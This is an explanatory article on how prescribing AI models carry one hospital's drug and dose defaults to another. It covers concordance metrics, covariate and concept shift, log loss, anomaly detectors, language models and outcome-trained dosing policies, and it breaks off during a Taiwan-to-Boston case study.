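# Distribution shift in clinical prescribing: how AI models carry one hospital's defaults to another

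## What a prescribing model learns from, and what changes at a new hospital

Prescribing models suggest medicines, set doses, or check orders that clinicians have written. Nearly all of them learn from past practice, either directly from the prescriptions of particular hospitals or indirectly from text about how doctors prescribe. Hospitals then use these models in settings they did not learn from. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. In prescribing, this shift is harder to interpret because two competent hospitals can give the same patient different drugs and both be right.

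The UK has no national guidance on which antibiotics to start for severe sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) of unknown origin, so each hospital decides for itself. *P12 National variation in antimicrobial management of ‘sepsis of unknown origin’* (Soper, Youngman and Jones, 2025) compared the local guidelines of 79 NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, for a 65 kg adult who comes to the emergency department with this condition and has no penicillin allergy or severe kidney failure. Guidelines from 78 trusts covered the case, and they named 22 different regimens. The most common, co-amoxiclav plus gentamicin, appeared in 18. Among the trusts that used gentamicin, most chose a dose of 5 mg per kilogram (325 mg for this patient), and the others chose 7 mg per kilogram (455 mg).

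Some of that spread is justified. Bacteria in one region resist drugs that still work in another, and UK trusts typically write their own guidelines to reflect this, according to *The international dimensions of antimicrobial resistance*. Some is probably habit, though Soper and colleagues counted regimens without checking them against local resistance. Either way, junior doctors who rotate between trusts have to learn each one's guidelines and formulary (the list of medicines that a hospital, insurer or country supplies or pays for), microbiologists reported in *Perspectives of clinical microbiologists on antimicrobial stewardship programmes within NHS trusts*.

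Suppose a model has learned from a trust that starts treatment with co-amoxiclav and gentamicin, and a second trust installs it. More of the bacteria around the second trust resist co-amoxiclav, so its guideline names another regimen. The model processes the weight, blood tests and allergy field correctly, but it still recommends the first trust's regimen of co-amoxiclav and gentamicin.

A model's default is the drug, dose or threshold for acting that it uses when the record does not settle the choice. A default is miscalibrated when it fits the practice the model learned from but not the site (a hospital, clinic group or health system) where clinicians use it. A reading error is a mistake about what the patient's record says. For example, a model that missed a penicillin allergy in the record might recommend co-amoxiclav, which contains a penicillin, and loading the local guideline into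 the model would not fix that. Both failures lead the model to recommend a wrong drug, so telling them apart takes a deliberate test.

### The kinds of prescribing system

The simplest kind of prescribing model is a recommender trained on electronic health records (EHRs), the software that stores patient data and handles most hospital prescriptions. In *HEM-Med*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) built and tested one on 90,545 intensive-care records from 149 US hospitals. It takes the hospital's identity and the patient's diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results, and recommends a set of drugs from a list of 161. Other recommenders are trained on data from a single hospital. The stroke-drug model in *Multi-label auxiliary decision-making model for pharmacotherapy of ischemic stroke* was trained only on records from Cangzhou Central Hospital in China, and its developers warn that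 it may have overfitted to that hospital's prescribing protocols.

Some tools leave the choice to the clinician and flag orders that look unusual, usually through anomaly detection. *Better medicine through machine learning* explains that the software uses past orders to estimate how probable an event is in its context, such as a certain dose for a patient of a certain age, and flags the order if that probability is very low. In *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions*, Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained such a tool on 2.8 million medication orders at CHU Sainte-Justine, a mother-and-child hospital in Montreal. In their study, "atypical" meant only that an order departed from usual prescribing patterns. They accepted that, as a result, the model matched the hospital's practice too closely to transfer to another institution. They also advised against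 using it alone, since some unusual orders are legitimate and some common ones are poor practice.

Dosing policies handle treatment that clinicians adjust repeatedly, such as fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Every four hours, one model imitates clinicians and proposes doses, and another, trained on which patients survived, picks among the proposals. The options are 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five levels of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The levels above zero are quartiles of the doses in the training data, so "level 3" means fairly high by the standards of the hospital that supplied the data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients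 with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, developed a comparable policy for steroid doses, in one-day steps.

Language models such as Gemini or GPT learn from large amounts of text rather than from one hospital's records, but that text still reflects the habits of the countries it came from. Researchers test these models both as prescribers and as reviewers of existing prescriptions. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave the coded records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025, and an expert clinician graded the results. One woman had two ramipril prescriptions, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, because her doctor intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet supplies. The model read both entries correctly but missed this British prescribing convention, so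 it called the pair a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller one. In other records it mistook Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, for a product containing clopidogrel, and in one case for an opioid, so it was working from an incorrect list of the patient's medicines.

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 such failures by cause. Thirty came from misunderstanding how British care works and 25 from factual errors. Most of the rest were lapses of judgment, such as acting before gathering information. Neither count cleanly measures defaults or reading errors. For example, the factual errors include 11 cases in which the model applied a threshold that contradicted UK guidelines, and such a threshold could easily be the default somewhere else.

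### Why a match with the record is not proof

An EHR shows what a clinician prescribed but not what would have been best. Most evaluations still treat the prescription as the correct answer and report some version of concordance, the share of cases in which a model's recommendation matches the clinician's choice. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) reports F1, a score that falls when the model adds drugs to the recorded combination or leaves them out, so a higher F1 means closer alignment with what was prescribed. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses agreement with the clinician as one measure of a dosing policy.

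Xiao and colleagues call the recorded drugs "ground truth", the field's standard term, but about 11.66% of the drug pairs in those recorded sets may interact. A patient on 14 drugs, roughly the average in these records, has 91 pairs, so at that rate ten or eleven of them would carry a warning. Intensive-care doctors accept some of these risks knowingly, so the figure is not an error rate. But a recommender with perfect concordance would reproduce every one of these pairs, whether the doctor accepted the risk or overlooked it.

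Concordance can also count a good answer as wrong. Metoprolol and carvedilol are both reasonable for heart failure, but a model that suggests one when the doctor prescribed the other is marked wrong. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning real prescriptions into multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are inappropriate for the patient. A physician checked 95 of these options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate. The best of 16 language models chose exactly the recorded set in 46% of questions. In some of the mistakes, a model overlooked information stated outright in the record. The format removes the penalty for suggesting a reasonable alternative, but the doctor's prescription is still correct by definition.

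Antibiotic prescriptions are often poor. *An Integrated Framework for the Implementation and Strengthening of Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs* summarises a survey of 67 Latin American hospitals, in which 63% of antibiotic prescriptions followed guidelines. Among prescriptions meant to prevent infection after surgery, only 22% did. *Guideline Adherence in Antibiotic Prescribing to Patients with Respiratory Diseases* reports that general practitioners prescribed antibiotics in about half of the cases of bronchitis, sinusitis and tonsillitis in which they were unnecessary under the guidelines. Departing from a guideline can be right for a particular patient, but that is unlikely to explain so many departures.

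Normand and colleagues concluded that they could not use later coded entries in the record to identify which prescriptions were mistakes, so they relied on the expert instead. The patient's medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of medication reviews coded as finding a problem, and after 30.2% of those coded as finding none.

Dosing policies learn from patients' outcomes, but the record shows each patient's outcome only under the treatment they received. Pei and colleagues explain that a model that imitates clinicians therefore reproduces their practice without improving on it, while a model that optimizes the estimated outcome tends to choose treatments that clinicians rarely gave, where the estimate is mostly extrapolation. *Medical world models* (2026) points out that physician behaviour and institutional practice also confound past treatment. For example, if a unit saves a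 strong drug for its sickest patients, the drug will look deadly in that unit's data.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A little notation helps to say what changes when a model moves. At any one site, the chance that a record contains a certain kind of patient together with a certain drug is

P(patient, drug) = P(patient) × P(drug | patient, site)

"Patient" means everything in the record before the order, including age, diagnoses, test results and which tests nobody ran. The first factor describes who arrives at the site and what staff write down about them. The second is the chance that clinicians at the site prescribe the drug to a patient with that record. Xiao and colleagues estimate a simple version of this chance by calculating the fraction of a hospital's patients with a given diagnosis, procedure or abnormal result who received each drug. They then subtract the same fraction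 across all hospitals to find how much more or less often the hospital prescribes the drug to these patients than hospitals do overall.

Covariate shift is a change in the first factor while the second stays the same. For example, heparin and enoxaparin both prevent clots, but Chen and colleagues note that only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment, and that holds at every hospital. A model trained where patients with severe kidney impairment are rare may handle them badly at a hospital with a large dialysis unit, even though doctors at both hospitals would prescribe identically for each of them. Differences in record-keeping also count as covariate shift. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) moved a tool from one Korean hospital to two others. The tool flags risky anticoagulant orders, and at one of the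 new hospitals its machine-learning part produced a larger share of the alerts than it had at the original hospital, probably because more laboratory results were missing.

Concept shift is a change in the second factor, which is what clinicians prescribe, or ought to prescribe, for the same patient. Antibiotics for cystitis, a bladder infection, are an example. Guidance typically recommends a drug as a first choice only where at least 80% of local bacterial samples are susceptible to it, according to *Change of Antibiotic Susceptibility Testing Guidelines from CLSI to EUCAST*. Suppose a drug works against 85% of samples at one hospital and 76% at another. A woman with cystitis should get it at the first hospital and a different drug at the second, for a reason that isn't in her own record. The share of samples counted as susceptible can differ even when the bacteria don't. The same paper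 compared an American and a European standard for reading laboratory tests, and the share of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* samples counted as susceptible to meropenem fell from 88.1% to 78.3% solely because the standard changed.

The definition covers both what clinicians do and what they should do, which can differ. In *Guideline Adherence in Antibiotic Prescribing to Patients with Respiratory Diseases*, the share of acute bronchitis cases treated with antibiotics ranged from 18% to 83% across general practices, and differences between patients did not explain the variation. Moving a model from the 18% practice to the 83% practice involves a large concept shift in what clinicians do but none in what they should do. Tuning the model to the 83% practice would raise its concordance with clinicians there but make its advice worse.

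Moving a model to a new hospital usually involves both shifts. When Pei and colleagues took a dosing model trained on American data to an intensive-care unit in Beijing, 34% of the patients there had died, compared with 15% in the American data, and the team refitted the dose levels using local records. A shift in patients is easier to spot because the hospital can compare its patients with the training data before anyone uses the model, whereas finding a concept shift requires local prescriptions, local guidelines or someone who knows them.

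### Calibration and AUROC

Many of these models put out a probability, and two measures of its quality recur in the literature. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool gives a hundred orders a 20% chance of needing a pharmacist's intervention, about twenty should turn out to need it. AUROC measures ranking. Take at random one order that needed intervention and one that did not; AUROC is the chance that the first has the higher score, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Halve every score and AUROC stays exactly where it was, while calibration is ruined. (A miscalibrated default is something else again, a choice that suits the wrong site, and a model that outputs no probabilities can have one.)

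The Korean anticoagulant tool ranked orders well even though some of its scores were badly calibrated. Jeong and colleagues gave a score of 1, nominal certainty, to every order that broke one of their rules. At the home hospital, rules produced 67 alerts, but pharmacists intervened on only 12 alerts of any kind. Those scores were far too high as probabilities, yet the tool's AUROC was still 0.916.

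At the two outside hospitals, AUROC slipped to between 0.87 and 0.88 in the main tests. The share of alerts that pharmacists found useful fell much further at one of them, from 86% at the home hospital to 26.5%. Errors in reading patient data cannot explain this drop, because 309 of the 310 alerts there were technically correct, meaning that the patient's data met the alert's conditions. The share of alerts that led to an intervention rose, from 13.6% to 26.5%. Pharmacists at the outside hospital found 82 alerts useful and made 82 interventions, so they seem to have called an alert useful only when they acted on it. Pharmacists at the home hospital found 76 useful and acted on 12. Although all the reviewers had attended the same training session, part of the drop probably came from pharmacists at the two hospitals using different standards to judge whether an alert was useful.

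## How one hospital's choices become a model's default

The usual way to train a prescribing model on records is to hide a clinician's order, have the model guess it from the rest of the record, and adjust the model until its guesses improve. Rough, Dai and colleagues (2020) did this in *Predicting inpatient medication orders from electronic health record data*, using more than three million orders from one academic medical centre. At the moment of each order, their main model ranked 990 possible medications, and 55% of the drugs physicians ordered were in its top ten. Another recommender, *ClinicNet*, uses similar earlier cases to anticipate the medications, procedures and consultations that a clinician will order. Both models are trained to predict what clinicians order, whether or not the order helped the patient.

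### What log loss rewards

The standard training score is log loss. For each past order, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the drug the clinician chose. A probability of 80% scores 0.22, and a probability of 20% scores 1.61. Lower scores are better, and a model that was certain of the chosen drug scores zero.

Now take all the patients at one site whose records look the same to the model. Let q(d) be the share of them who received drug d, and p(d) the probability that the model gives to d. The average log loss over these patients is

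−Σ q(d) ln p(d) = −Σ q(d) ln q(d) + Σ q(d) ln [q(d) / p(d)]

The first term on the right measures how varied the site's own prescribing is, and no model can change it. The second measures the mismatch between the model and the site. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p(d) = q(d) for every drug. The best possible model by this score therefore reproduces the site's own prescribing frequencies. Training brings real models closer to those frequencies, but they only approximate them, especially for rare kinds of patient.

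If a patient's record shows a severe allergy to a drug, that drug's share of prescriptions, q(d), should be close to zero at any competent hospital, and a model trained anywhere will learn to avoid it. When the record isn't enough to determine the choice, q(d) reflects what local clinicians tend to prescribe, and the model learns that as its default.

Clinicians also act on things that the record has no field for. Writing u for all of these, the frequency that the model learns is an average over them:

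q(d) = Σ P(d | record, u) × P(u | record, site)

Suppose three hospitals each give drug X to 80% of patients with a certain record and drug Y to the rest. At the first, the pharmacy runs out of X one day in five. At the second, four of the five consultants trained in a department that favoured X. At the third, 80% of patients have insurance that pays for X, but the training data leave out insurance. A model trained at any of the three would give X the same 80% probability for these patients. But doctors at the first hospital prefer X whenever it is in stock, the choice may not matter much at the second, and doctors at the third need to check the patient's insurance.

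### Two hospitals with identical patients

Another invented example puts numbers on what happens when such a model moves. Hospitals A and B treat identical patients. A gives 80% of them drug X and 20% drug Y, while B gives 10% X and 90% Y. A model that has learned A's frequencies perfectly has a log loss of 0.50 at A:

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

At B its probabilities are the same, but the clinicians' choices are different:

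−(0.1 ln 0.8 + 0.9 ln 0.2) = 1.47

A coin toss would score 0.69 at either hospital, so the model's 1.47 at B is much worse than guessing at random. About 1.15 of that comes from the mismatch between the model's predictions and B's prescribing, and the rest comes from variation in B's own prescribing. If the model recommends only its top choice, X, it agrees with clinicians 80% of the time at A and 10% of the time at B. The two hospitals' patients do not differ, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

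Adding B's records to the training data fixes the problem if the data also indicate which hospital each record came from. If nothing in the data indicates the hospital, and each hospital contributes half the records, the model can do no better than predict 45% X and 55% Y, which matches neither hospital.

| Training data | Model's probabilities (X / Y) | Log loss at A | Log loss at B | Agreement at A | Agreement at B |
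|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 80 / 20 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 80% | 10% |
| A and B, site unknown | 45 / 55 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 20% | 90% |
| A and B, site known | 80 / 20 at A, 10 / 90 at B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 80% | 90% |

The pooled model averages 0.69 across the two hospitals, barely better than the coin toss. Its top choice is Y, which now differs from what A's clinicians choose four times out of five. A site label only helps hospitals in the training data, because the model has learned nothing about a label for a third hospital.

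Prescribing can differ widely between areas of the same country. MacKenna, Curtis and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Patterns of Clinical Interest in Clinicians' Treatment Preferences*, searched three months of English general-practice prescribing in 2017 for drugs that a few areas used far more than the rest. Pericyazine, an old antipsychotic, made up 24.1% of antipsychotic prescriptions in Norwich and 0.6% nationally. Promazine made up 29.9% in Bolton and 1.1% nationally. When predicting which antipsychotic a patient would be prescribed, a model trained only on Norwich's prescriptions would give pericyazine a probability of about one in four, while a model trained on the pooled national data, with no information about the area, would give it less than 1%.

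The team counted prescriptions and did not match patients, so differences between patients could explain some of the gap, though a fortyfold gap is hard to explain that way. They did not investigate the cause, but they noted that both drugs had appeared in the local formularies and that GPs usually continue antipsychotics that specialists started. A few psychiatrists' preferences could therefore affect GP records for years. There is little evidence for pericyazine. A 2014 Cochrane review found five usable studies and could not determine the drug's effect in schizophrenia. A model cannot infer any of this from prescribing frequency alone.

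### Traces of the hospital in the rest of the record

Patient records reflect the hospital that produced them, even when its name is left out. They rarely contain a disease's causes and effects directly. They contain test results, images, billing codes and notes, and staff at each site decide which tests to order, when, and on which machines. They often order a test because they already suspect something. At one hospital, a missing potassium result might mean that nobody was worried, while at another it might mean that the laboratory closes at weekends. A flexible model will use all of these patterns, because its training score does not depend on whether a pattern comes from the disease or from the ward's routine. Human experts do something similar when they ask who ordered a scan and why.

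Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how much of a model's performance can come from clinicians' own actions. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data that clinicians had initiated. With demographics, information available at admission and the first day's charges, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published results for models that used the full record. A first-day charge for a test or treatment shows that a clinician thought the patient needed it, so a model can perform well by relying on clinicians' judgment while adding little information beyond it.

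A powerful model trained on data from several hospitals can often infer which one a record came from using such traces. The pooled model in the invented example could therefore produce the result in the bottom row of the table without a site label. At a third hospital, it would apply A's habits or B's, depending on whose paperwork the new records resembled.

Almost every recorded observation depends to some degree on local practice, so deleting everything that varies between sites would throw away most of the information about the patient. A more ambitious remedy splits the model in two. Each site trains a process model on its own data to estimate the patient's actual state from the local record, as P(C, E | O, T, S), where C and E are the causes and effects of the disease, O the observations, T the site and S the staff's decisions about what to record. All sites share a disease model, which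 uses those estimates to predict P(Z, Y | C, E), where Z is the disease and Y the variable to predict. If the estimates of C and E are accurate enough, the site no longer influences the prediction.

One model for eye scans worked in two stages. The first mapped the layers of tissue, and the second used the map to determine whether to refer the patient. The model made referral errors on 5.5% of scans from its original type of scanner and 46% of scans from another type. Retraining only the first stage for the new scanner reduced the error rate on its scans to 3%.

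Separating the process models from the disease model solves only part of the problem for prescribing. It can remove differences in how hospitals record their patients, which are a form of covariate shift, but not the concept shift in what they prescribe. In the two-hospital example, the patients' true states are identical, so even perfect process models would pass identical estimates to the shared disease model. If Y is the prescription, P(Y | C, E) is still 80/20 at A and 10/90 at B. A prescribing system would need another local component for the choice of drug.

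### Tools that flag unusual orders

An anomaly detector learns the same frequencies but uses them to flag rare prescriptions rather than to make recommendations. The simplest version that Hogue and colleagues built at their Montreal hospital scored each patient's list of medicines by how rarely that exact list had occurred there. The version they showed to pharmacists used a neural network that compresses each list and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs unusual lists less accurately than common ones, so the reconstruction error serves as the score.

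The hospital's expectations also shaped the design. In an earlier in-house study, pharmacists had rated between 10% and 20% of medication lists as atypical, so the team set the assumed share of anomalies in the training lists at 20% for one family of models. The team judged those models partly by whether they flagged fewer lists in obstetrics and neonatal intensive care, where ordering follows protocols, than in oncology and general paediatrics. A hospital with looser protocols in obstetrics might have chosen a different model from the same candidates.

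Even at the tool's own hospital, rarity was a weak guide to which single orders pharmacists considered atypical. The final tool flagged 470 of 12,471 orders. Pharmacists judged 166 of these atypical, along with another 465 that the tool had not flagged. It did better on whole medication lists, catching 75% of those pharmacists called atypical. Anomaly detection can still find real problems. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes a chart review of alerts from MedAware, a commercial system, in which three-quarters of the alerts were valid and three-quarters of the valid ones were clinically useful.

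A detector's training data affects which prescriptions it flags as unusual. A crude detector might flag any antipsychotic that makes up less than 1% of the prescriptions in its training data. If it were trained on national data and used in Norwich, it would flag every prescription for pericyazine, which accounts for almost a quarter of all antipsychotic prescriptions there. A version trained on Norwich's data would not flag the drug at all. The evidence for pericyazine is weak, so the national version's alerts might prompt a worthwhile review. But it would produce the same alerts for a drug that Norwich had good local reasons to prefer.

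Other checking tools are trained on pharmacists' decisions, so they learn those pharmacists' threshold for acting. Jeong and colleagues trained the machine-learning part of their Korean anticoagulant tool on 75,200 prescriptions from one hospital. It learned to identify the 812 prescriptions (1.1%) that pharmacists had acted on for reasons such as a wrong dose or a duplicated drug. The model therefore estimates the chance that a pharmacist at that hospital would intervene, and the team acknowledged that this may partly reflect the hospital's own standard. When pairs of pharmacists later reviewed every prescription over a few days, they judged that 2.6% needed intervention at the original hospital and 8.5% at one of the new hospitals. That difference probably reflects both the prescriptions themselves and what each hospital's pharmacists thought was worth a call to the doctor.

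### Language models

Developers first train a language model to predict each next piece of a huge body of text, minimising log loss, the same score used for the record-trained recommender. After a phrase such as "the first-line treatment is", the model's probabilities therefore approximate how often such texts continue with each drug. These texts include guidelines, textbooks, exam questions and online discussions, and sources that contribute more text count more. To extend the invented example, suppose that nine-tenths of the relevant text comes from a country that prescribes like hospital A and one-tenth from a country that prescribes like hospital B. The model's default probability for X would be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%. But a user may be able to shift the probabilities a long way by stating the country or pasting in the local guideline.

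At a later stage, in a common version of the method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores reflects the share of raters who preferred one to the other. If 80% of raters prefer the answer with X, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. At a penalty strength of 1, this training multiplies the odds of X by e^1.39, or 4, which raises its probability from 73% to 92%. If the raters all practise in the country that supplied most of the text, their majority for X is hardly independent of the majority in the text.

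### Training on outcomes instead

Instead of just copying clinicians' habits, a model could learn from what happened to their patients. A cautious version of this idea still imitates clinicians, but only those whose patients do well. Researchers tried it with records from an academic hospital for 2010 to 2013. They compared the 30-day mortality of each clinician's patients with the expected rate, and identified 397 low-mortality and 110 high-mortality clinicians out of 1,822. They then trained recommenders on the patients of each group and of all clinicians together. Across six common admission diagnoses, the recommender trained on all clinicians' patients matched guidelines best, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the low-mortality group. The hospital's own hand-written order sets scored 0.65 to 0.77.

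A model that imitates a crowd of clinicians can give respectable advice, probably because individual quirks average out. The crowd's model was also trained on five times as many patients. But averaging does not remove a habit that everyone shares, and all of these clinicians worked in the same hospital.

In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Individualized Treatment Rule*, Wu, Luedtke and colleagues (2020) trained a treatment rule directly on outcomes. They used Taiwan's national insurance claims for 32,277 people with first-episode schizophrenia who had each started one of 15 antipsychotics. Treatment counted as a success if, for 12 months, the patient did not die in hospital, was not admitted for any reason, and did not switch to or add another antipsychotic. The team used 121 variables to estimate each patient's chance of success on each drug, adjusting for how likely that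 patient had been to receive it. The rule recommends the drug with the highest estimated chance.

In the 9,676 patients whom the team had held back for testing, its recommendations looked nothing like Taiwanese practice:

| Drug | Prescribed | Recommended by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | 30.0% | 11.1% |
| Sulpiride | 28.4% | 1.1% |
| Quetiapine | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| Amisulpride | 7.0% | 30.2% |
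| Aripiprazole | 6.3% | 31.9% |

Wu and colleagues estimated that following the rule would raise the success rate from 44.5% to 51.7%, or one more success for every 14 patients. About half of the estimated gain came from replacing sulpiride. Only 10.9% of these patients had received the drug that the rule would have picked, so it would score very badly on concordance with doctors' choices. Wu and colleagues also estimated a 43.5% success rate if the same mix of drugs had been assigned at random. By that estimate, the doctors' matching of drugs to patients had added only about one percentage point, so a model that imitated them would have learned mostly how often they prescribed each drug.

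This is good evidence that training on outcomes can move a model away from a popular default. Whether the rule's choices are better is less certain, because the estimate of 51.7% comes from the same kind of records as the rule and has the same gaps. For example, among patients who received quetiapine when the rule recommended another drug, 42.4% did well, compared with an estimate of 37.9% for the recommended drugs. If the data contained everything that mattered, doctors should not do better than the rule, except by chance or by combining the recorded variables in a way the algorithms had missed. The team suggested that the doctors may have acted on something missing from the data. They called the rule preliminary and said it needed a clinical trial.

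Local practice also influenced which drugs the rule could recommend. The team left out antipsychotics that doctors rarely prescribed, as well as long-acting injections, which were uncommon for first episodes in Taiwan at the time. Injections later became more common there, but the rule still cannot recommend them. The rule also doesn't account for which drugs a hospital stocks, so a hospital without aripiprazole would get a recommendation it can't use for about a third of its patients.

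Even the outcome partly reflects local habit, because psychiatrists decide when to switch drugs. Where they switch quickly, the same response to a drug will produce more recorded failures. Wu and colleagues checked this by counting only psychiatric admissions as failures, and the rule still had a higher success rate, 86.9% against 81.7%. But admissions also depend on local practice. The team noted that hospitalisation at first diagnosis is uncommon in Taiwan but not in some other countries.

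Training on outcomes is harder for drugs that doctors adjust every few hours. For *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained sepsis dosing policies on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients, rewarding survival and penalizing death. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm learned to associate aggressive treatment with bad outcomes. It had almost no data on leaving them untreated, and that option looked better. In another run, the policy could choose only intubation as a treatment, and it intubated far more readily than clinicians did. The excess disappeared when the team added fluids and blood-pressure drugs to the options.

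It is also very difficult to test such a policy on old records. The standard approach reweights past patients so that they resemble patients treated under the new policy. Each patient's outcome receives the weight

w = Π π_new(action | state) / π_clinician(action | state)

where π is the probability of choosing an action and the product runs over every decision in the patient's stay. If the new policy always makes a definite choice, a single disagreement with the clinician sets the weight to zero. Return to hospital A, and suppose that its doctors choose between X and Y 13 times during a stay, independently each time. The chance that a patient received Y every time is 0.2^13, or about one in 1.2 billion, so A's records cannot test a policy of always giving Y. Even a policy of always giving X, A's usual drug, matches only 5.5% of patients.

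In the sepsis data, an average of 25 out of 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. These patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. The evaluation of a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action could use only 167 patients. Under one estimator, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy, because the patients who had received neither were the least ill.

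Gottesman and colleagues therefore advised researchers to stick to actions that clinicians had taken and to policies close to theirs. This advice is statistically sensible, but it ties an outcome-trained policy to the hospital's existing practice. Such a policy can select the best of the hospital's common practices, but it can't be used to determine whether another hospital's routine would be better.

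More recent studies have much larger datasets and better methods, but unrecorded causes remain a problem. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined OVISS, a 2025 study that used data from more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a second-line blood-pressure drug, in septic shock. OVISS projected that following its rule would cut the odds of death by 19%. Its data did not include the choice of antibiotics, the results of bacterial cultures, or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. An unrecorded factor could account for the whole benefit if its associations with vasopressin use and with the outcome were each at least 46%, and such a factor is plausible in septic shock. The reward used to train the model also depended partly on the researchers' choices. A death subtracted 20 points and each reduction in norepinephrine, the first-line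 drug, added 1, so Murray and colleagues warned that many small reductions could outweigh a death.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, ran the same analysis on two American databases. In records from a single Boston hospital, adding epinephrine to norepinephrine was associated with 9.7 percentage points lower mortality. In a database covering many hospitals, it was associated with 0.7 points higher mortality, but the confidence interval ran from 26 points lower to 28 points higher, so the second result neither confirms nor refutes the first. The team first had to drop 620 of the 3,035 eligible Boston patients because their estimated chance of receiving one of the treatments was below 1% or above 99%. The hospital treated such patients in nearly the same way, so its records included almost no similar patients who were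 treated differently.

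## Local prescribing norms and models moved between hospitals

Doctors at one hospital come to treat similar patients alike partly because they learn from each other. Junior doctors learn their first regimens from the seniors who supervise them, many keep those regimens for years, and colleagues continue to influence each other. *Visualizing nationwide variation in medicare Part D prescribing patterns* (Rosenberg, Fucile and colleagues, 2018) lists causes that earlier research had found for regional differences, including doctors' own preferences, self-reinforcing regional influences, "prescriber contagion" through social networks, the local mix of specialties, and formularies. The paper also analysed 2013 claims from Medicare Part D, the US drug insurance programme that mainly serves older people, covering 808,020 prescribers and 2,892 drugs. Prescribers grouped strongly by specialty, but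 large regional differences remained, and big cities tended to resemble other cities in the same part of the country. Drug claims don't show why a doctor chose a drug, so differences between patients account for an unknown part of the regional differences.

Norms can also differ between continents. Direct oral anticoagulants, such as apixaban, prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and their labels specify the dose. Jeong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 32% of such patients in Asia received a dose that differed from the label, compared with 22% in Europe and 14% in North America. The higher rate in Asia may reflect greater concern about bleeding. But other meta-analyses link doses below the label to more strokes and no fewer major bleeds, so a recommender that learned such doses from an Asian hospital's records would probably give poor advice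 even at that hospital.

### Habits built into the ordering software

Some local habits are settings in the software doctors prescribe with. Many hospitals build order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for common situations such as a pneumonia admission. The software may also fill in a default dose or list one route of administration above the others.

Wang (2026) measured the effect of two such settings in the outpatient departments of a large Chinese hospital, using 46 months of prescriptions from October 2022 to July 2026. The hospital pre-filled conservatively low doses and reordered the menu of routes to put those recommended in the drug's package insert first. Dose errors fell immediately by 39% (95% confidence interval 12% to 58%) and route errors by 46% (21% to 64%).

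Afterwards both error rates rose again, by about 0.9% a month for doses and 2.5% a month for routes. At that pace, route errors would return to their old level in roughly two years. The change in trend was no longer statistically significant after Wang adjusted for the seasons, so it is unclear whether the settings were losing their effect. The study also had no comparison hospital, so other changes around the same time could have contributed to the initial drop.

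Wang counted only errors, but a setting that nearly halves the number of wrong routes can presumably also influence choices between two reasonable doses. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors accept whatever dose appears on the screen, and the other half choose 5 mg for 60% of their patients and 10 mg for the rest. If the software pre-fills 5 mg, the hospital's records will show 5 mg in 80% of orders. If it pre-fills 10 mg, they will show 5 mg in only 30%. The patients and the doctors' opinions are the same in both cases, yet a model trained on the records would learn opposite defaults. If the hospital then used the model to pre-fill doses, the model's suggestions would influence the records used to train the next version.

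When a model does worse at a new hospital, different prescribing norms are only one possible cause. The new hospital may also code its diagnoses and drugs differently, or treat older or sicker patients. The remedy for those covariate shifts is better data mapping or broader training data rather than new defaults. Researchers have tested several prescribing models at new hospitals, but they rarely designed the tests to separate these causes.

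### A Taiwanese error detector in Boston

Chin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model*, took a model from Taiwan to the United States. It checks whether each drug on an outpatient prescription has an evident reason to be there. The developers built it from 1.34 billion prescriptions that Taiwanese doctors issued between 2011 and 2015. For each pair of disease and drug, the model stores a ratio that is in essence

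Q = P(disease and drug together) / [P(disease) × P(drug)]

A Q above 1 means that the two appear on the same prescription more often than expected by chance. The team calculated Q separately for each sex and five-year age group. If the model finds no diagnosis or companion drug that explains a drug, it flags the prescription as "unsubstantiated". A drug counts as explained when Taiwanese doctors commonly prescribe it in that situation, so the model is a direct summary of Taiwanese prescribing norms.

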